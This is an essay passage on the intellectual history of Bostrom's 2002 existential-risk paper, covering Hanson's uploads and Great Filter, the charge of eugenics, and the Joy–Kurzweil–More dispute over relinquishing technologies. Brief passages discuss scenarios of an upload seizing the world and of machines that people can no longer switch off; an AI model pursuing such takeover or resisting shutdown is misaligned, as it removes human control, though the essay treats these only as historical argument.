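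The circle overlapped with the nanotechnologists and the writers on superintelligence. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered what would happen if people could copy minds. He thanked Moravec, Vinge and More for comments on his drafts, and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle for earlier discussions. Many of these discussions took place on the extropians' list. In May 2001 Bostrom told the list that he had spoken at "the most recent Foresight gathering" without explaining what Foresight was. By the time he wrote about existential risk, these people had been reading one another's work for years, so it is hard to say who first had some of the ideas.

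In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce, a British philosopher who wanted to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted a broader and more academic organization than the Extropy Institute. The association's *Journal of Transhumanism* published Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in its first volume, and later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Bostrom's 2002 paper therefore appeared in a journal that his own association had started. He thanks several anonymous referees in the paper, but referees for such a journal were unlikely to ask him to justify the goal of becoming posthuman.

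Bostrom, Pearce, More and about twenty others also signed a *Transhumanist Declaration* in 1998. They wrote that it would be tragic if technophobia and needless prohibitions prevented technology's potential benefits, and also tragic if intelligent life went extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. These two tragedies correspond closely to a crunch and a bang in the 2002 paper. The second also concerns "intelligent life" in general, as the 2002 definition does.

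However, the Declaration doesn't treat lost benefits and extinction as the same kind of disaster. It doesn't require the loss of benefits to be permanent, so a ban that delayed a useful drug by ten years might count as tragic by its standard. In 2002 Bostrom included only losses from which humanity could never recover, and put them in the same category as extinction.

Bostrom also relied on *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which he and others had written in 1999. He cites it in four places: on the meaning of "posthuman", on uploads, on the slowness of human evolution, and on the idea of steering evolution by taxing the most ruthless competitors.

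### Why anyone would want to be posthuman

The strongest argument for a posthuman future starts from things almost everyone already values. People want to stay healthy, remember more, understand difficult things and have more time with the people they love. If ten more healthy years are good for a 60-year-old, they are probably good for a 90-year-old who still wants them, and it's hard to name an age when this stops being true.

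We also have little reason to think our present limits are the best ones. Natural selection favored bodies and brains that helped our ancestors reproduce in the conditions they faced, whether or not these gave us the lifespan or intelligence that would make our lives go best. We already use glasses, vaccines and schools to overcome some of these limits, and transhumanists saw no principled place to stop.

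In *Transhumanist Values*, a manuscript he cites in the 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that there may also be valuable experiences we can't yet imagine. A chimpanzee can't know what it is missing by being unable to follow a novel or a proof, and we might be just as unaware of what a much greater mind could enjoy. He thought the ways of living open to human beings were probably a tiny part of what was possible.

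One objection is that a person who changed this much would no longer be the same person, so the benefits would go to somebody else. More had written his doctoral dissertation on this sort of problem. A transhumanist can reply that children become adults with very different abilities and desires, and we don't usually regard growing up as a kind of death. This reply works fairly well for gradual changes that people choose for themselves, but less well for a sudden change into something whose interests we can't understand.

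I think the harder problem for Bostrom's purposes lies elsewhere.

The case supports letting people become posthuman if they want to. But the 2002 definition would count it as a disaster if nobody ever could, even if everyone were content. Someone can value the option without putting its loss in the same category as extinction. Bostrom's strongest reply is that a permanent loss would bind all later generations, including those who would have chosen differently.

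The circle's influence is clearest in a passage on shrieks. Bostrom considers the view that a desirable posthuman world would contain as many as possible of the people now alive, since many of them very much want not to die. On that view, a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, unless life extension or cryonics saved most of them first. In a note he gives the death rate as 150,000 people a day, which comes to about 4.4 billion deaths over eighty years.

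This view would greatly change the practical advice. If delay is a disaster, we have a reason to hurry towards technologies that might also kill everyone, but if only extinction and permanent stagnation count, we can wait until the technologies are safer. Bostrom says the issue involves "a profound axiological problem" (a problem about what is valuable) and leaves it unresolved.

### Hanson's uploads

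Hanson published his essay on uploads in *Extropy*. He supposed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch might be extremely difficult. People might then learn to scan a brain and model its small parts on a computer before they understood how the whole brain worked. He compared this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program.

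The most important consequence would be cheap copying. Hanson explains it with an upload who works as a contract lawyer.

1. She agrees to let somebody copy her if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living.
2. The copy borrows the cost of its hardware and repays the loan from its wages.
3. As long as contract lawyers earn more than this minimum, she has reason to allow more copies.
4. The extra lawyers push wages down, until they approach the lowest wage that any such upload will accept.
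5. After many rounds of copying, most uploads descend from those who were most willing to work hard for little and invest the proceeds in further copies.

A few willing uploads are enough to start this, because their copies can soon outnumber everybody else. Ordinary human evolution is too slow to keep up with a changing world, but uploads don't have to raise and educate their children. Hanson therefore expected Darwinian selection to become a powerful influence on human values again. It would eliminate spending on "frills" that didn't contribute enough to long-term productivity.

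Bostrom's "evolutionary whimper", in which competition eliminates the "hobbyists", has almost the same mechanism as the scenario in Hanson's essay. The appendix that describes it refers readers to one of Bostrom's own papers, not to Hanson's. But Bostrom cites the essay elsewhere in the article and thanks Hanson for comments, so it was very probably one of his sources.

Hanson said the scenario excited him. He expected total wealth to rise, and he thought people who owned shares in the new economy could grow richer without working. He didn't see the poorer copies as victims, because they came from minds that preferred many poor copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. But Bostrom worried that selection might remove the things that make life valuable, and perhaps consciousness as well. Hanson's argument about preferences doesn't resolve this worry, because selection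 would also determine which preferences survived.

Bostrom cites the essay for his shriek in which one upload takes over the world, though Hanson thought a violent takeover unlikely. Hanson compared it to short people rising up one night to kill all the tall people. Short people don't do this, partly because they have tall friends and partly because they might be the next victims. He recommended integrating uploads into ordinary society so that they would have similar reasons to keep the peace.

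That is a sensible answer to the fear of a revolt by uploads as a class, but it doesn't address a single upload that becomes far more intelligent than everyone else. Hanson assumed that people would understand too little about the brain to improve it much, while Bostrom imagined an upload redesigning itself. Hanson did expect another kind of concentration, in which billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. He thought this would be more likely if politicians delayed the technology, because computers would be cheaper by then and give the first uploads a bigger advantage, so he wanted uploading to come sooner.

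### A race between the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, dated 17 March 1998, Hanson (1998) applied similar reasoning to space. He imagined colonists who settle at "oases" around stars, grow, and launch "seeds" towards more distant stars. If nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases, the frontier will eventually belong to whoever can sustain the highest average speed.

As an invented example, suppose that oases are ten light years apart and that ships travel at half the speed of light, so each journey takes 20 years. One group stays at each oasis for 180 years before moving on, so it advances ten light years every 200 years. A second group strips each oasis of what it needs in 30 years, so it advances the same distance every 50 years. After 10,000 years the first group has spread 500 light years and the second 2,000. The second group ends up controlling the frontier because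 it spreads faster, even if it is no wiser or happier.

In the July 1998 version, Hanson used this selection effect to predict how long colonists would stay at an oasis, how many seeds they would launch and how fast the seeds would fly. He could do this for an unknown civilization without knowing what its members wanted. The method assumes that competition continues, so it could fail for a civilization that controlled all its own colonists.

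Bostrom cites this paper in his discussion of whimpers. He reports that a colonization race might burn up our "cosmic commons", because selection would favour replicators that use all their resources to send out more probes. He adds that such a race might be impossible to stop once it began, so the only remedy may be not to start one. A disaster that might take millions of years therefore has some relevance to present policy.

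### The Great Filter

Hanson's third contribution begins with the absence of visible aliens. Life on Earth tends to spread into any place it can use, and he expected some of our descendants to do the same in space. Yet no civilization seems to have colonized our solar system or rebuilt the stars we can see. Hanson (1998) concluded in *The Great Filter* that at least one step between dead matter and a civilization spreading across space must be extremely improbable.

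He listed the steps as a suitable star system, the first reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with large brains, our present stage, and expansion into space. If the improbable steps are behind us, we have already been lucky, but if they are ahead, most civilizations like ours fail. Discovering life that arose independently on Mars would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and that a difficult step is more likely to lie ahead of us.

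Hanson used an example with locks to explain why the fossil record can't settle this by showing which steps took longest. A burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. He will almost always fail, but when he succeeds, he spends an average of 0.20 hours on the third lock and 0.24 hours on each of the last two. The fifth lock is a hundred times harder than the third, but it takes only slightly longer in the successful cases, because a burglar who spends longer on it runs out of time.

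Because we are looking back from a success, a difficult evolutionary step may have taken no longer than a much easier one, provided that both were unlikely to happen in the time available. Hanson tentatively counted nine hard biological steps, then added one for getting the right planet and another for humanity's survival. If these eleven steps each cut the chances by a factor of a hundred on average, about one star in 10²² would produce a civilization that spread. The part of the universe we can observe has about 10²¹ stars, so it wouldn't be surprising if none had produced one.

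Hanson thought most of the filter was probably in our biological past, but he still suggested extra caution about ecosystems and dangerous physics experiments. He referred readers to Leslie's book for a long list of disasters that might stop us. He also pointed out that his worry doesn't depend on the doomsday argument, because someone who rejects Leslie's reasoning about birth rank still has to explain why we see no signs of life elsewhere.

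Bostrom follows this argument closely. Hanson wrote that if we can't find the filter in our past, "we'll have to fear it in our future". Bostrom writes that if it isn't in our past, "we must fear it in our (near) future". He also calls the discovery of life on other planets "bad news". Bostrom cites Hanson here, and Hanson had thanked Bostrom for comments in 1998, so this is a rare case where the documents show contact in both directions.

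*The Great Filter* also comes close to Bostrom's broad definition of disaster. When Hanson estimates what it would take to explain the filter, he supposes that we have only a one per cent chance of "not destroying ourselves soon (or permanently banning colonization)". Either extinction or a permanent ban would explain why we see no other civilizations, even though a civilization that banned colonization would survive, perhaps happily. Hanson thus had a practical reason to group the two outcomes, while Bostrom grouped them because both would destroy what he considered valuable. Bostrom may have got the idea partly from Hanson, but he doesn't say so.

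| Idea in Hanson's work | Where it appears in the 2002 paper | Does Bostrom cite Hanson there? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads may come before artificial intelligence (1994) | Shriek: one upload takes over | Yes |
| Copying makes values evolve quickly (1994) | Whimper: the appendix on evolution | No |
| Competition selects the fastest colonists (1998) | Whimper: the colonization race | Yes |
| The improbable step may be ahead of us (1998) | Estimating the probability of disaster | Yes |

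The two also disagreed about how to prevent unwanted evolution. Hanson thought this would require a strong world government to regulate childbearing, economic growth and even the spread of ideas. He thought it would also have to be undemocratic enough to stop competition from returning through politics. Bostrom's solution, the singleton, could be a democratic world government containing many different independent groups. He doesn't explain how such a government would prevent voters from gradually favouring the types it was supposed to restrain. Hanson had identified a real difficulty, and anyone who relies on a singleton needs to address it.

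### Extinction on the mailing list

The extropians were discussing extinction before Bostrom gave it a new name. On 28 August 1998, two weeks after Bostrom had praised Leslie's doomsday argument on the list, somebody objected that if the argument was right, nobody could do anything. Bostrom replied that people could reduce the particular threats. He mentioned "black goo" (apparently a deliberately destructive version of gray goo), meteors, high-energy physics experiments, nuclear and germ warfare, and environmental collapse.

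Another member, den Otter, asked what the World Transhumanist Association and the Extropy Institute might do about this besides educating the public. Bostrom expected the association's work to be mainly educational for the time being, but he thought transhumanists needed educating too. He wanted risks, and strategies for reducing them, to have "a much more prominent place within transhumanism".

Most of the dangers he mentioned reappeared among the "bangs" in the 2002 paper. His list didn't include badly programmed superintelligence, but it ended with "etc.", so he may have considered it a danger without naming it. He spoke of "risks and downsides" and "the risk of doom", but didn't use the term "existential risk".

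Others on the list were worried too. In July 1999 Yudkowsky argued that advancing technology makes it easier to cause mass destruction by accident. If the trend continued, he wrote, "one guy with a basement lab" would eventually be able to blow up the planet. Bostrom later made a similar prediction about deliberate destruction by "lone psychopaths" with nanotechnology. Both thought that the number of people needed to destroy the world was falling.

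Web searches of the list's archive turn up no use of "existential risk" before 12 May 2001, when Bostrom announced his paper. The archive is very large, so the searches may have missed an earlier use. But Bostrom called existential risks "a rather recently emerging category" and immediately explained what they were, which suggests that he didn't expect his readers to know the term. He probably introduced it to the list, though someone may have used it elsewhere before then.

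Members of the list soon began recommending the paper to one another. In February 2002, shortly before the journal published it, they discussed the top ten ways the world might end. Hal Finney, a programmer, thought that if humanity was extinct in a century, the cause would probably be a biological disaster, nanotechnology or runaway artificial intelligence, but he wasn't sure how to rank them. Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute replied that Bostrom's paper was "one of the more definitive works in this area".

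### The charge of eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's inherited qualities, historically by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. In the twentieth century, governments forcibly sterilized many people in its name. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that transhumanism and several related movements had inherited its ideals. They noted that Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading eugenicist. Torres had made the connection with existential risk in other work. Beard and Torres describe the first wave of research on existential risk as "explicitly transhumanist".

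The clearest evidence in the 2002 paper is an entry among the crunches called "'Dysgenic' pressures". "Dysgenic" is the eugenicists' word for a trend that worsens a population's inherited qualities. Bostrom writes that advanced civilization may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places intellectual achievement seems to go with having fewer children. If this continued long enough, we might evolve into a less intelligent but more fertile species, which he calls *homo philoprogenitus*. He cites no source for the claim about fertility.

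Critics also point to a message Bostrom sent to the extropians' list in 1996, when he was a student. He wrote that he thought black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur in describing how others would hear that statement. The message became widely known in January 2023.

Together, these points make a serious case. The same man, writing to the same circle, had endorsed a racist claim about intelligence and later listed the spread of less intelligent people as one way humanity's future might be ruined. Gebru and Torres's broader objection would remain even without the message. If the worst disasters include failing to become much more intelligent beings, the framework already ranks some kinds of mind above others, as eugenicists did.

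Defenders can answer that Bostrom doubts the threat in the entry itself. He notes that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, although researchers hadn't settled whether this reflected real gains in important abilities. He expects parents to be able to choose genes associated with intelligence and health soon. He also says that natural human evolution is much too slow to have a significant effect before other developments make the question irrelevant.

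These doubts are real, but they don't explain why he included the entry. He leaves out supernovae, supervolcanoes and a gradual loss of fertility because they seem too unlikely to cause extinction. He also says that he lists the risks in each class roughly in order of probability, and "dysgenic" pressures come third among the crunches, ahead of the possibility that becoming posthuman is too difficult. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the end of the entry, where he calls the process too slow to matter. Choosing genes is also an awkward source of reassurance, since some critics regard it as a new form of eugenics. Supporters reply that parents making their own choices is very different from a state deciding who may have children.

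Part of Bostrom's entry resembles Hanson's essay on uploads. Hanson mentioned the worry that minorities who value very large families might eventually dominate the population, citing the Hutterites, a religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. He dismissed the worry for the near future because evolution is slow. But he did not discuss there the intelligence of people with large families, which is the part of Bostrom's entry that critics object to.

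In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for the 1996 message, called it disgusting and repudiated it. He said he didn't support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. Some critics found the apology inadequate because he left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability. Oxford investigated. In August 2023 Bostrom published the university's conclusion that it didn't consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

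The apology concerns Bostrom's character and present views, so it can't settle whether the framework is sound. Defenders argue that a concept's validity is separate from its origin. An asteroid would kill everyone regardless of what the person who warned about it believed about race. Bostrom could also have deleted the entry on "dysgenic" pressures without changing the paper's definition, its four classes or his advice.

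This defence works better for bangs than for the other three classes. People can recognize extinction whatever they think of posthumanity, but a crunch is by definition a failure to become posthuman, so identifying one requires an opinion about posthumanity. In those three classes, the circle's values are part of the concept, and readers have to judge them on their merits. Valuing greater intelligence needn't mean thinking that less intelligent people matter less, just as valuing health needn't mean thinking less of the sick. Later writers have also kept much of the concept without the commitment to posthumanity. In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he doesn't define as becoming posthuman.

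## Bill Joy's warning and the dispute over giving technologies up

Bill Joy thought people should give up some of the technologies that transhumanists hoped would make people posthuman. He was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had helped create the Java programming language, so readers couldn't easily dismiss him as someone who disliked computers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned the readers of *Wired* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might lead to human extinction. Under Bostrom's definition, however, giving up these technologies permanently could itself be an existential disaster.

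### Where Joy got his fears

Joy traces his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle was objecting that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, and hearing someone he respected describe them as a near-term possibility shook him. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

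Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski imagined machines that could do everything better than people. People might rely so heavily on these machines to make decisions that switching them off would amount to suicide. Otherwise, a small elite would control the machines and have no further use for anybody else. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning.

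He found support for it in Hans Moravec's book *Robot*. Moravec wrote that mammals from North America eliminated nearly all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the continents. He thought robots in a completely free market would do the same to us by driving the price of matter, energy and space beyond what humans could pay.

Joy had known about Drexler's ideas for much longer. He read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and spoke at a Foresight conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler and decided that assemblers would probably arrive within twenty years. This was a large leap, because a molecular switch is much simpler than a machine that can build a copy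 of itself.

Joy cites Leslie's estimate of the overall risk, at least 30 per cent, without mentioning that it covers five centuries. In a note he adds that the probability is substantially higher if we accept the doomsday argument. But Leslie had already taken that argument into account in raising his estimate from a starting point of 5 per cent, so Joy seems to have misunderstood the figure. Joy also reports Kurzweil's view that we have a "better than even chance of making it through", and points out that neither estimate includes "horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction", some of which Bostrom's definition would include.

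Joy also quotes a passage from Carl Sagan about civilizations that discover science and soon destroy themselves. Bostrom doesn't cite Sagan in 2002, but he had probably read at least this passage in Joy's article.

### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Joy refers to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together as GNR, and contrasts them with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century.

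| | Twentieth-century weapons | GNR |
|---|---|---|
| What a builder needs | Rare materials and secret information, or large-scale facilities | Mainly knowledge |
| Who could use them | Mostly states | Small groups or individuals |
| Who develops them | Mostly government laboratories | Mostly companies, for profit |
| What happens after release | A bomb explodes once | One device or organism can become many |

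Joy calls the new danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments can guard plutonium because it is rare and hard to produce, but anyone can copy a design, and no government can recall it once it has spread. If the design is for something that reproduces, an attacker needs to make only one. Joy remarks that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

The contrast is a little less sharp than Joy makes it. Germs copy themselves, so some of the older weapons already had the property he feared most. Making a virus has also always required equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, published later in 2000, Joy makes the claim more carefully. He accepts that genetics still requires laboratory experiments, but he expects more and more of the work to move onto computers, until hardly anything prevents an ordinary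 person from doing it.

Joy also thought an attacker needn't be suicidal, because somebody could design a nanotechnological weapon to affect only one region or one genetically distinct group. This makes an attack more plausible, but a selective weapon that worked as intended wouldn't exterminate humanity. The greater danger would be one that spread further than planned. In Walker's interview, Joy says he is less worried about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result that nobody foresaw.

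### The case for relinquishment

Joy proposed relinquishment, or "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", after rejecting the alternatives. Some people hoped that humanity could escape into space, but Joy objected that most of us would stay behind and that the colonists might take the dangers with them. Others hoped for defences such as Drexler's active shield. Joy replied that a shield powerful enough to protect the biosphere might attack it by mistake, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought that defences against dangerous robots and germs would have similar problems and couldn't be ready in time anyway.

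Joy has a good argument for acting early. The Manhattan Project began because physicists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb, but they kept working after Germany surrendered. They also went ahead with the first test even though, by Joy's account, a calculation had put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Joy attributes this mostly to momentum. By the time a project nears success, the people best placed to stop it have spent years trying to make it work. If self-copying technologies are dangerous as soon as they exist, waiting until somebody has built one could be fatal.

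Joy thought the United States had already shown that relinquishment could work when it gave up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. Developing these weapons would have taken enormous effort, but other countries and terrorists could then have copied them easily. A rich country that did the difficult research would therefore be helping its poorer enemies, so it is safer if it stops, even if its rivals promise nothing. International conventions followed on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

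The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The biological weapons convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. Germ weapons also had little commercial value, whereas GNR might cure diseases and be very profitable. Joy recognized this second problem, and wrote that because GNR's civilian and military uses aren't clearly separate, inspectors would have to monitor companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, sacrificing some privacy and trade secrets. He proposed new protection for intellectual property, and wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

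Joy never lists the knowledge he wants people to give up. He might mean the design of a few deadly organisms or most of molecular biology, and many of the later arguments were partly about which he meant.

### Kurzweil on how much to give up

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he recalls that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. He also accepted that relinquishment "at the right level" was part of a responsible answer.

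But Kurzweil thought it would be a mistake to abandon a whole field. Nanotechnology wasn't a single project that a government could cancel, because engineers in many industries were making things smaller for many different reasons. Medicine also depended on progress in chemistry, biology and computing. Kurzweil wanted to keep nearly all technology, but he supported this point by again quoting Kaczynski, who wanted to reject all of it and had written that society couldn't keep the good parts without the bad. If governments banned a field, Kurzweil argued, research would continue underground and the least responsible people would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

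Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as Foresight's rule against machines that could copy themselves in the wild and Merkle's broadcast architecture. He admitted that the broadcast architecture couldn't work for living things, because they carry their own genetic instructions. That is a serious gap, since he expected engineered germs well before self-copying machines.

He relied on regulation, surveillance and rapid defence for those, and he took some comfort from the experience with computer viruses. They also copy themselves, but he estimated that the damage they caused was much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers. He added that a deadly threat would provoke a much stronger response.

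A deadly threat would probably make people try harder, but computer users can restore their files and learn from each attack, while nobody could recover or learn from an extinction. In Walker's interview, Joy says a defence against engineered viruses would have to stop every one, including kinds nobody had seen before, which he calls impossible. Kurzweil's evidence shows that a defence can work well on average, which isn't enough if a single failure could kill everyone.

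Kurzweil said that he and Joy disagreed, if at all, about the "granularity" of relinquishment. This is partly true, because Joy writes of relinquishing only "certain" GNR technologies. But Joy also thought that dangerous knowledge could be enough to cause mass destruction. If so, a rule against building particular machines would come too late, and people would have to restrict some of the research, which Kurzweil wasn't willing to accept.

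### More on disarmament and death

Max More was much angrier. He replied for the extropians in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He complained that Joy had hardly read anything on the subject. This was unfair, since Joy quotes Drexler and Moravec at length and cites Leslie and a paper on regulating nanotechnology. But Joy says little about the safeguards Foresight had developed.

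Max More argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that offered such large medical and military benefits. Nuclear weapons had spread even though they were terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He expected responsible countries to stop and hostile ones to continue, so he thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and put more work into defences.

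Joy drew the opposite lesson from biological weapons. Which of them is right depends on whether a country needs a technology to defend itself against it. A country can develop vaccines without making germ bombs, but Drexler's shield would require the same kind of nanotechnology as the weapons it was meant to stop. Joy's precedent therefore applies best to research useful only for attack.

More objects on ethical grounds that relinquishment would deny treatment to billions of people suffering from illnesses that the new technologies might cure. In the Extropy Institute reply, he compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. He accepts that relinquishment would be right if it required little sacrifice and made extinction much less likely, but he denies that it would do either.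 He also describes ageing and death as the "serial extinction of humanity", and thinks we tolerate it only because it happens to one person at a time.

He then goes further, arguing that even if relinquishment improved our odds of survival, it might still be the wrong choice for somebody who values knowledge and progress, because "mere survival" isn't enough. This comes close to Bostrom's idea of a crunch, in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. Bostrom was part of More's circle and may well have read the reply, which More also announced on the extropians' mailing list (*Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, More 2000). But Bostrom doesn't cite it, and More's view was common among transhumanists, so he need not have got the idea from this text.

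The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anybody was wise enough to choose which technologies to give up. In Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he points out that even with hindsight, we can't agree whether cars have been good for society. That is a reasonable objection to banning something like the car, but it is less persuasive for a machine that might consume the biosphere, because we don't need to weigh all its consequences to know that we should be careful with it. If we are so bad at predicting consequences, we also have less reason to assume that going ahead will be safe.

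### Brown and Duguid on what Joy left out

John Seely Brown, who directed the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy had left people out of the story. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accuse futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were trivial. Brown and Duguid had worked with Drexler and Merkle at Xerox, where simulations suggested that nanoscale devices were possible in theory, but nobody had a detailed plan for building a working system from them.

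The main comparison in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) is with nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that families would heat their homes and power their cars with uranium. In 1974 experts were still forecasting about 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century, but the actual number was around 100. Brown and Duguid attribute the difference to engineering problems, costs, protests, regulators and worried neighbours. They saw the same thing happening to genetically modified food. One company had earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with crops the maize had contaminated.

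These examples show that a technology's supporters don't always get their way, but both involved large companies and visible products. Neighbours can protest against a reactor because they can see it. Joy worried about small groups working with knowledge and cheap equipment, and it is much harder to protest against or boycott something you don't know about.

Brown and Duguid have a better reply to Joy's fear of self-replication, which is that nothing reproduces in isolation. An invasive seaweed was spreading across the floor of the Mediterranean because conditions suited it and it had no predators. A virus that kills too efficiently runs out of hosts. The first artificial replicators would probably be fragile and need carefully controlled surroundings, so people could limit them by changing those surroundings. This makes an accidental catastrophe less likely, but it doesn't rule out a replicator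 deliberately built to survive outdoors.

They were least convincing about computers. They thought machines were almost as far as ever from having the language skills of a five-year-old, and cited a 2000 conference at which experts rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. Their confidence was misplaced about language, at least, since machines can now hold fluent conversations.

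Brown and Duguid also feared that exaggeration could do harm. Thomas Malthus had calculated that population would grow 256-fold in two centuries while food production grew only ninefold. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up, but in the meantime his theory had helped to justify cruel treatment of the poor. Brown and Duguid worried that people frightened by Joy's predictions might similarly come to see civil liberties as a luxury.

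Still, they were glad Joy had raised the alarm. They thought some prophecies fail because people hear them and act, and hoped his would too. They wanted new institutions, like the regulators created in the atomic age. They described his remedy as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work, overlooking his calls for treaties and inspections.

Joy wanted new institutions too. In Walker's interview, he says we lack the mechanisms to make such decisions and will have to develop some. But he doubts that society will respond in time because he claims, without giving a source, that technology is changing about a thousand times faster than culture. Brown and Duguid's examples suggest that public opinion can sometimes change faster than an industry expects.

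### Disaster by definition

Bostrom cites Joy's article in the 2002 paper but doesn't discuss Joy's proposal. Bostrom's list of crunches does include two ways technological progress could stop for good.

One risk Bostrom describes is a "misguided world government or another static social equilibrium". He imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent any rebellion. Permanent, worldwide relinquishment would fit this description if it covered every technology that could make people posthuman. Another is "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman turns out to be too difficult. Nobody chooses this outcome, and Bostrom says in a note that we couldn't properly be said to have caused it. Elsewhere in the paper, though, he uses the term for any failure to develop a technological civilization, so he isn't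 consistent about whether it includes a deliberate halt.

Some kinds of permanent relinquishment would not be a crunch. If people gave up only machines that could copy themselves in the wild, as Kurzweil suggested, they could still become posthuman by other means. Joy told Walker that people might extend their lives substantially in their own bodies. He was much more hostile to moving minds into machines, because he thought the result wouldn't be human.

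To see how the definition affects the argument, suppose extinction has a value of 0, a good posthuman future has a value of 1, and a permanent human future without the relinquished technologies has a value of *v*. If going ahead has a probability *p* of ending in disaster, also valued at 0, its expected value is 1 − *p*. If relinquishment has a probability *q* of failing and ending in extinction, its expected value is *v*(1 − *q*). Relinquishment is the better choice when *v* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The probabilities in this table are invented.

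| Risk of going ahead (*p*) | Risk of relinquishing (*q*) | Relinquish if *v* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 1% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.5 |

Most of the dispute in 2000 and 2001 was about *p* and *q*. Joy thought *p* was high, Brown and Duguid thought he exaggerated it, and Kurzweil and More thought broad relinquishment would make *q* high as well. Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential disaster treats *v* as zero, because it counts permanent relinquishment as a disaster even when it works perfectly. Under that rule, we should go ahead with the technologies even with a 90 per cent chance of extinction if the only alternative is to remain human for ever.

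This doesn't answer Joy, because he disputes the value that the definition takes for granted. He wrote that immortality "is certainly not the only possible utopian dream", and he preferred a society based on concern for others. Somebody who agrees with Joy could put *v* at 1 or higher. Bostrom can say that they are using a different idea of potential, but he can't use his definition to show that they are wrong. He calls his rule only a rule of thumb and never says that all existential disasters are equally bad, so he needn't accept the extreme conclusion himself.

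Bostrom gives a better answer in his section on policy, where he argues that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least while there are many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on destructive replicators could be fatal. This is an argument about *q*, and someone who sees no value in becoming posthuman can still accept it. Bostrom thinks it is more practical to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

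### A halt that ends

The definition counts only permanent losses, so a temporary halt isn't a crunch, even if it lasts for centuries. The exception would be if a good future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, a view Bostrom leaves open. In a note on this view, he describes the daily death toll as part of an "ongoing, potentially existential, disaster", which is very close to More's complaint about serial extinction.

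Joy doesn't say how long relinquishment should last. The word suggests something permanent, but in Walker's interview he says much of the danger might disappear if we could agree that we "don't need to rush". He also accepts in his article that humanity will almost certainly have to leave the Earth within five billion years. If leaving requires some of the technologies he feared, even someone who cares only about survival would eventually have to take them up again.

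Bostrom and Joy are closer on a temporary halt than the definition suggests. In Bostrom's example of the first assembler, he wants to limit its uses "temporarily but effectively" until defences are ready, and he would use force against countries that refused. He would therefore enforce a temporary halt more harshly than Joy, who relied on treaties, inspections and the consciences of scientists.

It might be hard to make sure that a temporary ban on a technology ended. To prevent every breach, a government would need very thorough surveillance, which Bostrom lists among the tools that could make a misguided world government permanent. He still recommends developing it, because it would help to enforce necessary regulations, and he hopes to prevent abuse by letting citizens watch the agencies that watch them. That might expose officials who secretly prolonged a ban, but it would do little to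 end one that most citizens had come to support.

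## Whether replacement by machines counts as a disaster

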